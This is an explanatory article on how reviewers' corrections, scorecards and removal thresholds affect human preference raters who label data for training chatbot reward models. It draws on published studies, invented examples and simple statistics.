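# Audit feedback to preference raters and how it changes their labels

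## How reviewers' corrections reach preference raters

Companies that build chatbots train their language models partly on human comparisons. Preference raters are paid to read a prompt and two candidate responses and say which response is better, and often by how much. Many of them work for outside vendors rather than for the company whose model they judge. Companies still use human raters even though the models have improved. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review too.

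A project with hundreds of raters usually audits their work. A reviewer, who is a more senior rater or a member of staff, checks a sample of a rater's finished labels and can mark them wrong. Audit feedback is whatever the rater then hears about the result. It is meant to improve the labels, but raters also learn from it what the people who control their work want to see, and they can act on that knowledge without judging the responses any better.

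### One comparison, from label to correction

In an invented example, a user types, "Explain to my twelve-year-old why the Berlin Wall came down." Response A is five plain sentences. Response B is half a page long, tells the story of a family living on both sides of the wall, and dates the fall of the wall to 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, instead of 1989. The rater sees a seven-point scale below the responses: A much better, A better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B better, B much better. The rater likes the story, misses the wrong date, clicks "B better" and submits.

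Rating scales vary in practice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters a six-point scale with no tie option and a separate option for "neither response is valid". The researchers also asked them for a justification of one or two sentences.

Once the label joins a batch, someone picks part of the batch for audit, and the size of that part depends on the project. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), another NVIDIA dataset, project leads rechecked 15% of items two or three times a week and sent the corrections back to raters, each with a brief explanation that referred to the guidelines. Those raters were classifying text as safe or unsafe, not comparing responses, but few published accounts describe the feedback process so clearly. Checking was much heavier for *HelpSteer2* (2024), whose raters scored responses on separate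 qualities. At least two people reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks.

If the Berlin Wall label is in the sample, a reviewer reads the same prompt and responses and decides what the label should have been. Here, the reviewer notices the wrong date, 1991, in response B and changes "B better" to "A better". The correction then has to reach the rater. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups of people over about a year as they wrote multi-turn conversations. The in-house group could ask questions and got immediate, personal replies. Feedback for the external group went in a batch to an intermediary, who chose how to pass it on. Preference raters at a vendor may well get their corrections late and second-hand too, though this is an inference from a writing task.

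After the correction, the rater checks the dates on the next history question. This new habit matters more than the correction itself, which fixes only one label, because it affects every label the rater submits from then on. At the *Aegis2.0* sampling rate, reviewers recheck about 150 of every 1,000 items a rater labels. Feedback on those 150 helps shape how the rater labels the other 850, which no reviewer sees.

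Audit feedback takes three main forms. An explanation gives the reviewer's reason for changing a particular label. A scorecard sums up a rater's audit results over some period, sometimes with a rank. A removal threshold is the score below which the company suspends a rater or takes them off the project. One project can use all of them. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), raters marked personal information in text and received retraining that targeted common error patterns. Reviewers' checks also produced a "Quality Score" that helped managers decide whom to retrain, whom to remove and whom to give more work.

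### Where the labels go next

The labels train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which response people will prefer. The method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is still a good guide to how this works. The reward model gives each response a single number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. The model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is then

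P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance that a rater chooses A, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes responses, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

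Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that projects that collect ratings on scales of many points have often kept only which response the rater preferred when training the reward model. A correction from "B better" to "A better" then reverses the training label for that pair, while a correction from "B better" to "B slightly better" leaves it unchanged.

A habit that many raters share does carry over to the trained model, and its effect can be large. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of its summarization project, reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the trained models ended up writing at the maximum permitted length. Nobody has shown that feedback gave the raters that preference.

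### Correcting an error and replacing a taste

Preference labels mostly lack a correct answer that a reviewer can check them against. If a rater labels whether a photograph contains a bicycle, the reviewer can look at the photograph. But according to *Users as Annotators* (2025), true labels for preference data often do not exist, and the common remedies for poor quality are to retrain the raters or filter out their weaker data. Without true labels, retraining has to bring raters closer to someone's judgment, which in an audit is the reviewer's. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often only the better of those offered. Both responses may be wrong, or both may be good.

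Still, some corrections fix factual errors. The date 1991, for example, is wrong, and anyone can look it up. A rater who learns of the mistake will probably agree that the label should change.

Now suppose that Response B has the right date. The rater picks "A better" because they think a twelve-year-old will read five sentences but give up on half a page. The reviewer changes the label to "B better" because they think the answer is more complete and the family's story will stay with the child. The rater hasn't overlooked anything. The two reasonably disagree about what makes a good explanation for a child, and the reviewer has the authority to replace the rater's taste with their own. This correction may look exactly like the one about the date when it reaches the rater, and it may lower the rater's score by just as much.

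Written guidelines somewhat blur the line between error and taste. Wang and colleagues told raters of programming answers to consider whether the code had enough comments. A preference for code with few comments is a matter of taste until a company writes such a rule, after which a rater who ignores comments is making an error by the project's standard. But how many comments are enough is still a matter of taste, so a reviewer can cite the rule while applying a personal view of it. Many real corrections probably mix error and taste in this way.

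A study can be designed to keep the two kinds of judgment apart. For *TasteRoute* (2026), a project on AI-generated video, nine raters first checked each clip against a shared rubric for faults such as garbled text or impossible motion. Then they ranked the clips by their own preference. The researchers left these preferences uncalibrated because they were building a system that adapts to each user and wanted to capture differences in taste. A company training one assistant for everybody has more reason to want its raters to agree.

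### OpenAI's summarization project

The best-documented early attempt to steer preference raters through feedback began with poor agreement between OpenAI's researchers and their hired raters. In the work behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the two groups agreed only 38 percent of the time (give or take 5 points) on which of four summaries of a Reddit post was best. Guessing would have given 25 percent. OpenAI later wrote that the raters often gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the trained models reflected this.

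For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. They paid about 80 contractors by the hour. Newcomers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

The feedback continued after the real labeling began. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a common pool, which let the researchers see which raters disagreed with each other and show raters the disputed cases. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves and checked each rater's choices against those labels. They ran a shared chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the lowest performers.

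Feedback through these channels could correct raters' errors and also teach them the researchers' tastes. The written instructions listed qualities of a good summary, including accuracy, clarity and brevity, in rough order of importance. The researchers acknowledged in them that no firm rules existed for trading one quality off against another, and told raters they would pick this up "through practice and feedback on our website". An invented detail in a summary is an error, but how much clarity to give up for brevity is closer to a matter of taste, and the researchers openly relied on feedback to teach raters theirs.

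On a set of comparisons between summaries from one of the project's models, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (±4). Guessing between two summaries would give 50 percent agreement. The raters therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which is roughly the most one could expect. It is impossible to say how much of this agreement came from the feedback, because the project had no comparison group without feedback and had already let go of raters who agreed too little.

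The researchers had written the definition of a good summary, yet they agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs. Agreement rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can raise agreement by drawing attention to a sentence someone missed, or simply because one colleague talks another into agreeing, and the percentage alone doesn't show which happened.

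Leaving out the raters with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate, so on this task low agreement was a poor guide to which labels to discard. The researchers also worried that raters' standards might drift, so in most batches they repeated one type of comparison, between a model's summaries and the human-written originals. Raters' preference between the two stayed about constant. This showed no sign that the continuing feedback was changing their preferences, though their earlier training could already have changed them.

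OpenAI wrote that it is fairly easy to settle what makes a good summary, but that researchers' labels are probably not the right "gold standard" where people disagree about how a model should behave.

### What laboratories have published since

OpenAI kept up this close contact with raters in its next large project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), through a screening test, an onboarding process and another shared chat room. Raters who passed the screening agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group that was not screened, and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. It is therefore hard to credit the screening with making raters agree, though it may have affected the labels in other ways.

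More recent accounts are patchy. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The fullest descriptions come from dataset makers.

*PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish language models, describes a procedure similar to the one OpenAI used in 2020. Raters first scored and ranked 100 gold items, whose answers experts had fixed in advance. They received individual reports, discussed their mistakes in group debriefings, and could start live work only if they agreed with the experts closely enough. Senior reviewers, called super-annotators, then spot-checked every batch and gave feedback or asked for clarification when ratings seemed inconsistent or unjustified. They also looked out for frequent ties, which the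 guidelines allowed only in exceptional cases. Because the main task was to rank four responses, an expert's ranking could reflect a good deal of taste as well as fact.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) aimed to record how preferences differ across five countries, and its audits mostly left the choice itself alone. The exception was a set of training items in which only one response addressed the prompt. In one, the user asked for a science essay, and the alternatives were a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. Raters who failed two of these items were removed. For the other items, auditors graded raters' reasons for their choices as high, medium or low. A group of 500 raters could leave training only when at least 85 percent of the sampled reasons earned a medium or better. In the main phase, raters had to explain 28 percent of their choices, and those who repeatedly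 gave poor explanations were removed. The team says it relied mainly on extra guidance, but it removed more than 350 people, compared with about 3,600 in the final dataset. Under this kind of audit, the rater who prefers five plain sentences for a twelve-year-old passes if the reason is good, though an auditor who dislikes the choice may grade the reason lower.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers tentative evidence that how a vendor handles its raters can affect their labels. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and their final scores cluster around "better" for one response or the other. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the raters for prompts in languages other than English, and their scores cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments.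 Alternatively, they suggest, two models' responses may have differed less on the multilingual prompts, which came from an older and probably easier collection. Because the two vendors' raters worked on different prompts, the data can't show which explanation is right.

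## Explanations attached to individual corrections

A full correction has five parts: the verdict that the label was wrong, the label the reviewer wanted, the reason for it, the guideline behind the reason, and a way to dispute the decision. Projects can leave out any of these except the verdict, but a rater learns little from a verdict alone. On the seven-point scale from the Berlin Wall example, a rater who hears only that "B better" was wrong still has six labels to choose from, including "B much better". Knowing the right label settles the direction, but the rater still needs the reason to know which of the many differences between the responses mattered. The guideline helps them judge whether the reason applies to other items or is one reviewer's opinion of this one. Raters also need to know what they are disputing before they can make much use of a way to dispute it.

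### One correction written three ways

Take the version of the Berlin Wall comparison in which response B, the longer one, has the wrong date. The reviewer changes "B better" to "A better" and could send any of these messages:

- "Incorrect."
- "I prefer the shorter one."
- "Under the accuracy guideline, a factual error in the main answer outweighs style. Response B says the wall came down in 1991. It came down in 1989."

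Suppose the user in the rater's next item wants to explain to a ten-year-old how plants make food. The short response says that plants use oxygen to make sugar. The long one describes a leaf's day and correctly says that plants use carbon dioxide.

A rater told only "Incorrect" has to guess whether the problem last time was the length, the story, the tone or the date, and a wrong guess turns a sound correction into a bad habit. "I prefer the shorter one" is easy to apply, but here it leads the rater to choose the response with the error. The reviewer was right about the Berlin Wall label, but not because of length. A rater who received the third message checks the science and chooses the long response. They could also have looked up the date the wall fell and challenged the reviewer if he or she had it wrong.

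The third kind of message isn't always possible, though. If both responses are accurate and the reviewer simply likes short answers for children, "I prefer the shorter one" is the honest explanation, and adding a guideline clause would misrepresent a personal preference as a rule.

### When feedback arrives, what it contains and who gives it

*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) classifies feedback to online workers by timeliness, specificity and source. Immediate feedback reaches people while they are still thinking about the task. Delayed feedback gives assessors more time, but by then the worker may have forgotten the item or lost interest in it. Providing immediate feedback takes a lot of labor. In the paper's experiment, participants wrote reviews of products they owned, and a researcher assessed each review while the participant was writing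 the next. This took about 60 hours over seven days, and the assessments still came too late for 52 of the 207 participants.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* provides some evidence on timing. The in-house group, which got its feedback directly, wrote better conversations than the external group, but fewer and less varied ones. However, the in-house group earned an hourly wage, while the external group had a financial incentive for each task. This difference could also explain why the in-house group took more time and care.

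Feedback varies in specificity, or how much detail it gives. In 2012, most platforms for small online tasks told workers only whether their work was accepted or rejected, which Dow and colleagues called "a single bit of feedback". At the other extreme, a reviewer writes a personal comment on every item. A rubric, which is a list of prewritten statements, falls in between. Ticking the statements that apply saves the reviewer time, but the list may not cover everything worth mentioning, so Dow and colleagues also left a space for free comments.

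Explanations can come from an expert, another worker or the worker themselves. Experts know the standard, but they often underestimate how hard a task is for beginners, or explain it in terms that beginners don't understand. In the product-review experiment, people who graded their own reviews against the rubric averaged 6.35 out of 9 on later reviews, and people graded by an expert averaged 6.01. The difference could easily be chance. Only 20 of the 67 people who started as self-graders remained in the analysis, so this is weak evidence that the two methods work equally well.

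Writers revised 56.5 percent of their reviews after expert feedback, compared with 24.8 percent after grading themselves. The researchers suggested that the expert's comments may have been more concrete, or that writers may have felt someone was paying attention or feared losing their pay. Preference raters have a similar motive to go along with a reviewer whose explanation hasn't persuaded them, since the reviewer's verdict can count against them.

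### How Appen's customers write the reason

Companies that set up labeling jobs on Appen's platform can mix gold items, which Appen calls test questions, into the ordinary work. These are normally visible gold, meaning that a worker who misses one sees the right answer and a reason for it. The company writes the reason. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends writing it in full sentences and referring directly to the job's instructions. It also recommends explaining why the right answer is right and the others are wrong, and giving workers something to improve.

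For jobs in which workers rate how well a product matches a search, Appen's *Guide to: Running a Search Relevance Job* adds that the reason should mention how the writer found the answer. Workers can probably reuse this part most. A preference rater who reads "I looked up the date" can do the same on other history questions, but will rarely need that particular date again.

A company writes these explanations before anyone has answered, so everyone who misses a question reads the same text, whatever their mistake. Someone who picked B for its story and someone who misread the scale would each have to find the part that applies to them. An explanation that covers the wrong answers as well as the right one helps them find it.

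Appen also lets a question have several right answers when the judgment is partly subjective. In a job on the mood of tweets, both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" can count as correct. A preference project could similarly accept any degree of "A better" and correct only raters who chose B. Workers can contest a question and say why. Their scores change if the company then corrects the answer or withdraws the question, according to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*.

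### What a reason adds to the right answer

The experiments that compare kinds of feedback use tasks with known answers, so applying their results to preference rating is an inference. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) is the cleanest test of adding a reason to a correct label. It taught online workers to recognize five butterfly species, three handwritten Chinese characters, or retinal scans of two eye conditions and a normal eye. Each worker guessed the category of 20 images and got feedback after every guess. Some saw only the right category. Others also saw the image with its informative regions highlighted, such as the white spots on a butterfly's wings. A neural network trained to classify the images had picked out these regions. Everyone then classified 20 new images without feedback.

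About 40 people took part for each combination of images and teaching method. When the teaching images were chosen at random, highlighting raised average accuracy on new images from 51.1 to 62.6 percent for the eye scans and from 47.1 to 58.9 percent for the Chinese characters. Accuracy for the butterflies rose only from 65.2 to 67.3 percent, a small difference for groups of this size.

The researchers also wrote an algorithm to choose teaching images that were typical and had clear explanations. It raised accuracy on the eye scans to 72.4 percent, but accuracy on the characters was only 46.4 percent, slightly worse than with random images and no highlighting. The fourth image was an odd-looking version of the character workers had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. The researchers suspect that it confused them for the rest of the session. Accuracy on the characters reached 65.4 percent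 after the researchers rebuilt the algorithm to use people's judgments of which characters looked alike and rated the clarity of the explanations by hand. A project that explains mainly its strangest disputes to new raters could confuse them in a similar way, even if the explanations are good.

Explanations had a much smaller effect in a recent experiment on algebra. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the fencing around a field, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a standard explanation, and a third read that plus two or three sentences that a language model wrote about their mistake. The last group discussed the problem with a language model, which asked questions to lead them to the answer.

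Neither kind of explanation reliably led to higher scores on the following test than the equation alone. Yet the groups that got more than the equation rated their feedback as more helpful, so raters' approval of an explanation is poor evidence that they learned from it. The discussion group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two explanation groups on questions similar to the practice problems, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It did no better on the other questions, and its practice took nearly twice as long.

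The two experiments may have had different results because the right answer reveals more about the mistake in one than in the other. Someone who wrote x + 2y = 500 can find the mistake by comparing it with 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but someone who sees the name of an eye disease still doesn't know where in the scan to look. A corrected preference label is more like the name of the disease, because "A better" doesn't point to the sentence with the date in it. A reason that does point to that sentence should therefore help preference raters more than explanations helped the people learning algebra.

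### Explanations from experts and from other workers

An explanation can also be wrong. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016) asked 240 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which ingredients in pictured meals contained protein, fat, carbohydrate and fiber. Each worker did 20 meals: five without feedback, ten with one of the kinds of feedback in the table, and five more without. The table shows how much accuracy, judged against a dietitian's answers, changed between the first five meals and the last five.

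| Feedback on the ten meals in the middle | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Expert's answers, with reasons | +7.5 |
| Other workers' majority verdict, with reasons | −0.2 |
| The same verdict, with the number of votes for it | −0.4 |
| Other workers' most popular answer | +1.6 |
| All the answers other workers gave, and how common each was | +3.0 |

The expert's feedback helped most, with a gain of 11.1 points on five recurring ingredients, such as beans and avocado. These workers got the verdict, the right answer and the reason together, so the result doesn't show how much the reason contributed. Verdicts from other workers also came with reasons but had no effect. About one in five of those verdicts was wrong, and more than one in three for nuts.

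Seeing the full spread of other people's answers did seem to help. Most mistakes were omissions, and the other answers could remind workers of what they had left out. For example, the most popular answer for avocado was fiber alone, but some people had ticked fat, which the dietitian also counted. The 3-point gain is less certain than the paper suggests, because a p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence when researchers run the same test on six groups.

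A reviewer who corrects a wrong date is like the dietitian, but one who corrects a rater on a matter of taste is closer to another worker with an opinion. Explaining that opinion doesn't make it more likely to be right.

### Whether raters take in the explanation

Even a correct explanation doesn't help a rater who skims it. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared ways to train people for multi-step web searches. Nearly 1,900 workers started the first experiment, though many dropped out. Those who stayed answered up to five test questions, and all but the untrained group did two training exercises first.

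Workers without training answered 48 percent of the test questions correctly. Those who did two extra practice questions with no feedback got 54 percent. Another group tried the same two questions and then saw the right answer and an expert's full solution, the method closest to an audit correction. They got only 51 percent. Workers who read the two expert solutions without trying the questions first did best, at 61 percent. Those who checked two solutions by other workers, whether right or wrong, got 55 percent.

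Surprisingly, people learned less from a solution when they had attempted the problem first. The researchers think that people who have just made a mistake look for that mistake and skip the rest, as students do with returned homework. In support of this, one common error, giving an intermediate result as the final answer, made up a smaller share of wrong answers in this group than in any other. They seem to have learned to avoid that error without learning better ways to search.

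Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The researchers paid the readers a small fee and kept them on each solution for at least 30 seconds, but they neither paid nor required the others to read the solutions. Also, 39 percent of the readers finished all the tasks, compared with 19 percent of the people who had to try the questions first.

A second experiment tested whether workers' own solutions could replace the expert's. Workers who checked a short solution and then a long one scored 59 percent, the same as those who read the expert solutions. A subgroup of 34 who checked two fairly long solutions scored 69 percent, but the researchers chose this group after seeing the data. In the first experiment, workers who checked longer solutions, which showed more of the method, tended to do better later. Whether the solution had the right answer made no clear difference.

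For preference raters, this suggests that a correction on one item may fix one error without changing the rest of their judgment. A rater who is told about a wrong date may start checking dates but still not check quotations. Raters might learn more from a few complete worked comparisons, or from grading other raters' reasons, but no one in these experiments compared chatbot responses.

### When reviewers withhold the reason

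Some companies have a motive to withhold the reason for a correction. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an instruction to the reviewers who check the work of OpenAI's contractors: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI". People who know what reviewers look for can hide it more easily. Reviewers' clues include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast.

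This argument is reasonable for clues to cheating, but it doesn't extend to most label corrections. A contractor who learns that dashes revealed their AI use can delete the dashes and keep using AI. But if a rater learns that response B lost the comparison because of a wrong date, the obvious way to act on that is to check dates, which is what the company wants. Whether to give a reason depends on whether a rater can satisfy it without doing the work any better. "I prefer the shorter one" is also a bad reason to give, since anyone can pick the shorter response without reading either.

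Secrecy also does harm when the suspicion is mistaken. The same document bans AI-detection tools as unreliable and has reviewers judge the overall pattern of someone's work, so they will presumably accuse some honest people. One contractor's termination letter cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI, but an honest contractor couldn't tell from such a letter what to change or how to respond. Unclear standards are already a grievance in this line of work. Communications Workers of America's report on US data workers, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, has sections on "unclear evaluation metrics" and "inadequate training". A reviewer could at least name the rule and the item in question without revealing the clues that raised the suspicion.

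Companies using Appen can withhold even more with the "Hide Answer" setting, which keeps workers from seeing the answer, the reason, or that the item was a test. This makes it harder for workers to share answers, but Appen warns that they also learn nothing from the question. The setting applies to individual questions, so a company can keep some gold items secret to measure its workers and use others to teach them.

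## Scorecards and removal thresholds

A scorecard combines a batch of audits into one number, while an explanation covers a single label. Raters have good reason to worry about their score, because they can lose the work if it falls below a removal threshold.

### From audited labels to a score

The basic score is the agreement rate, the share of audited labels on which rater and reviewer gave the same answer. On a seven-point scale, the company has to decide what counts as the same. If it requires an exact match, "B better" from the rater and "B slightly better" from the reviewer count as a disagreement. If it accepts labels within one step of each other, they count as agreement. It can also ignore strength and count it as agreement whenever both people favored the same response or both chose a tie. The Berlin Wall label, which the reviewer changed from "B better" to "A better", is a disagreement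 under all three rules.

Two people can also agree by luck. Suppose a batch compares a new model with a much weaker old one, and rater and reviewer each pick the new model's response 90 percent of the time. If both were choosing at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the items. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

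Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random pickers get a kappa of 0, although their raw rate would clear a threshold of 80 percent. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement in a lopsided batch like this one, where even 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

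An invented scorecard for one rater might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels audited | 25 |
| Exact agreement on the seven-point scale | 14 (56%) |
| Agreement within one step | 22 (88%) |
| Agreement on A, B or tie | 21 (84%) |
| Kappa for A, B or tie | 0.72 |
| Removal threshold | 80% agreement on A, B or tie |
| Rank on the project | 34th of 60 |

The rater chose A 12 times, B 10 times and a tie 3 times, and the reviewer chose them 13, 11 and 1 times. Observed agreement is 84 percent and chance agreement is (12 × 13 + 10 × 11 + 3 × 1) / 25², or 43 percent, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.72. This rater keeps the job, but would lose it if the company applied the same 80 percent threshold to kappa. A scorecard that shows only "84%" is hard to interpret without the rule used to judge it.

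### What a disagreement can mean

A rater's score adds together all the marks against them, whether a mark comes from the rater's error, the reviewer's error, or an honest difference in taste.

Reviewers' errors can account for most of the disagreements counted against a rater. Suppose each comparison has two possible answers, one of them right, and the rater picks the right one 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 86 percent of the labels. The other 14 percent count against the rater, but the reviewer is wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

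Honest disagreement is harder to measure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, built a mathematical model of it for preference raters. The rater considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a comparison she considers, she picks response A with probability p, which is the share of careful people who would prefer it. The reviewer picks A with probability p_e. Across all comparisons, the chance that the two agree is

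(1 + c̄η) / 2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). It is close to 1 when both people nearly always lean toward the same response, and close to 0 when most comparisons are close calls.

If every comparison splits careful people 80 to 20, reviewers included, c̄ is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. A rater who considers every comparison carefully then agrees with the reviewer only 68 percent of the time. A rater who flips a coin on 64 percent of the items also scores 68 percent on a different batch where every answer is obvious. Kappa doesn't distinguish these two raters either. When A and B are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa equals c̄η, the rater's care multiplied by how far the rater and reviewer share a taste, which is 0.36 in both cases.

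The fully careful rater would reach 85 percent agreement only if the comparisons split people about 92 to 8. On OpenAI's summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so a rater who agreed with a reviewer at that rate would fall short of an 80 percent threshold.

### A good rater and a small audit

A rater whose overall agreement rate is above the removal threshold can still score below it by chance. For example, a rater might agree with reviewers on 85 percent of her labels if they checked every one, but they check only 25 per period, and the company removes anyone who scores below 80 percent. She needs at least 20 agreements to stay, so she fails if she has six or more disagreements.

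If each audited label has an independent 15 percent chance of being a disagreement, the probability of exactly k disagreements is

P(k) = C(25, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(25−k)

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 25. This is the binomial distribution, which also follows from the model by Liu and colleagues.

| Disagreements | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 16.1% |
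| 3 | 21.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% |
| 5 | 15.6% |
| 6 or more (fails) | 16.2% |

She has about an 84 percent chance of passing any given window. Her chance of passing six independent windows in a row is 0.838⁶, or about 35 percent, so the company has about a 65 percent chance of removing her at some point, even if her work doesn't get worse.

A company can lower that risk by checking more labels, pooling several windows, or giving a warning first. The next table compares her with a rater whose true agreement rate is 70 percent and whom the company presumably does want to remove.

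| Rule over six windows | Labels checked | Removes the 85% rater | Removes the 70% rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 labels per window, removal at the first failure | 150 | 65% | over 99% |
| 100 labels per window, removal at the first failure | 600 | 34% | over 99% |
| 25 per window, a warning, then removal at any later failure | 150 | 25% | over 99% |
| 25 per window, a warning, then removal only if the next window fails too | 150 | 11% | 97% |
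| One decision at the end, on all the labels together | 150 | 4% | over 99% |

Checking four times as many labels helps less than waiting longer to act on the original 150. But waiting also keeps a poor rater at work longer. The strictest rule catches the 70 percent rater in the first window about four times out of five, while a single decision at the end leaves them at work for all six windows. A warning is a reasonable compromise, and it gives the rater a chance to improve, which these calculations leave out.

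None of these rules helps a careful rater whose taste differs from the reviewers', because her true agreement rate is low and a bigger sample only measures it more precisely.

Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels a company would have to check to judge a rater's care reliably. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, it took between 100 and 500, even with an ideal test based on exactly how people would split on every comparison. The fourth dataset had clearer winners and needed far fewer. They concluded that checking that many labels every week is impractical for a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, because a company able to do so could have its experts do the labeling instead. The 15 percent sampling rate in *Aegis2.0* would mean checking 150 of that rater's labels a week, near the bottom of the 100-to-500 range.

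### How removal raises the average

A removal threshold can raise a pool's scores without any rater improving. If half of 100 raters have a true agreement rate of 85 percent and the other half 70 percent, the pool's average is 77.5 percent. If the company audits 25 labels from each rater and removes everyone who scores below 80 percent, it loses, on average, 40 of the weaker raters and 8 of the stronger ones. The true average of those who remain is about 82 percent.

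In that example, the company does at least end up with labels that match its reviewers' more often, but part of the rise on its scorecards can be luck. If all 100 raters had a true agreement rate of 85 percent, those who passed would average about 87 percent in that window because the company had removed the unlucky ones. In the next window, they would average 85 percent again.

When a project removes raters, a rising average score is therefore weak evidence that its feedback works. Better evidence would come from following the same raters over time, or from experiments that attach consequences to feedback for only some raters. Removing raters who scored low because of their taste also narrows the range of preferences in the data.

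### What theory says about paying for a score

Companies can also tie pay to the score. Economists study such arrangements with the principal-agent model, in which an employer pays for effort that it can't observe. In Liu and colleagues' version, the company announces how it will pay, and the rater then decides what share η of the comparisons to consider carefully. More care takes more effort, and the rater dislikes risk. The company sees only how many of n checked labels pass.

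The model has no true labels. A careful rater's choice is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, and a careless rater's is a coin flip. The company wants raters to be careful but can pay only for agreement, so it uses agreement as a stand-in for care.

It can do so with a pass/fail contract, which pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if the agreement rate clears a threshold, or with a linear contract, which raises pay steadily with the agreement rate. Both give the company less than it could get if it could see η directly, because luck in the audit makes the rater's pay uncertain and she wants compensation for the risk. Liu and colleagues proved that this shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/n under linear contracts, the fastest rate any contract can achieve, but only at 1/√(n log n) under pass/fail contracts. Going by these rates alone, checking 400 labels instead of 100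 would cut the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44 percent under pass/fail pay.

A removal threshold is also pass/fail, so the result suggests that companies waste some of the information in their audits by using the score only to decide who stays. This is an inference, because the model covers a bonus on top of a base wage, not the loss of all future work. In the model, raters can raise their scores only by taking more care, while real raters can also try to guess what the reviewer wants.

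Liu and colleagues prefer to compare the rater's label with a second label from the same rater, not with a reviewer's. The company shows the rater some comparisons twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. If a careful rater rarely changes her mind, this measures care without penalizing unusual taste. In the example where comparisons split people 80 to 20, if the rater is careful 90 percent of the time and, when careful, contradicts herself on only 1 percent of repeats, one repeated item carries about 30 times as much information about care as one item checked by a reviewer. But the method depends on careless raters answering at random, and someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would pass easily.

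Gold items can also separate care from taste, if nearly everyone who reads them would give the same answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied a bonus for raters who score above a threshold on them. If raters' care were fixed, the uncertainty about whether a careful rater passes would shrink exponentially as the company added gold items. But a more accurate test lets raters pass with a smaller margin, so in the model they cut their effort until they are just above the threshold, where luck still matters. The researchers proved that this slows the improvement to the same 1/√(n log n) rate, and that in some cases no pass/fail test can do better.

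They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items that look like ordinary work. They suggest choosing candidates from the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. These items probably have obvious answers, so a rater could get all of them right and still judge close calls poorly.

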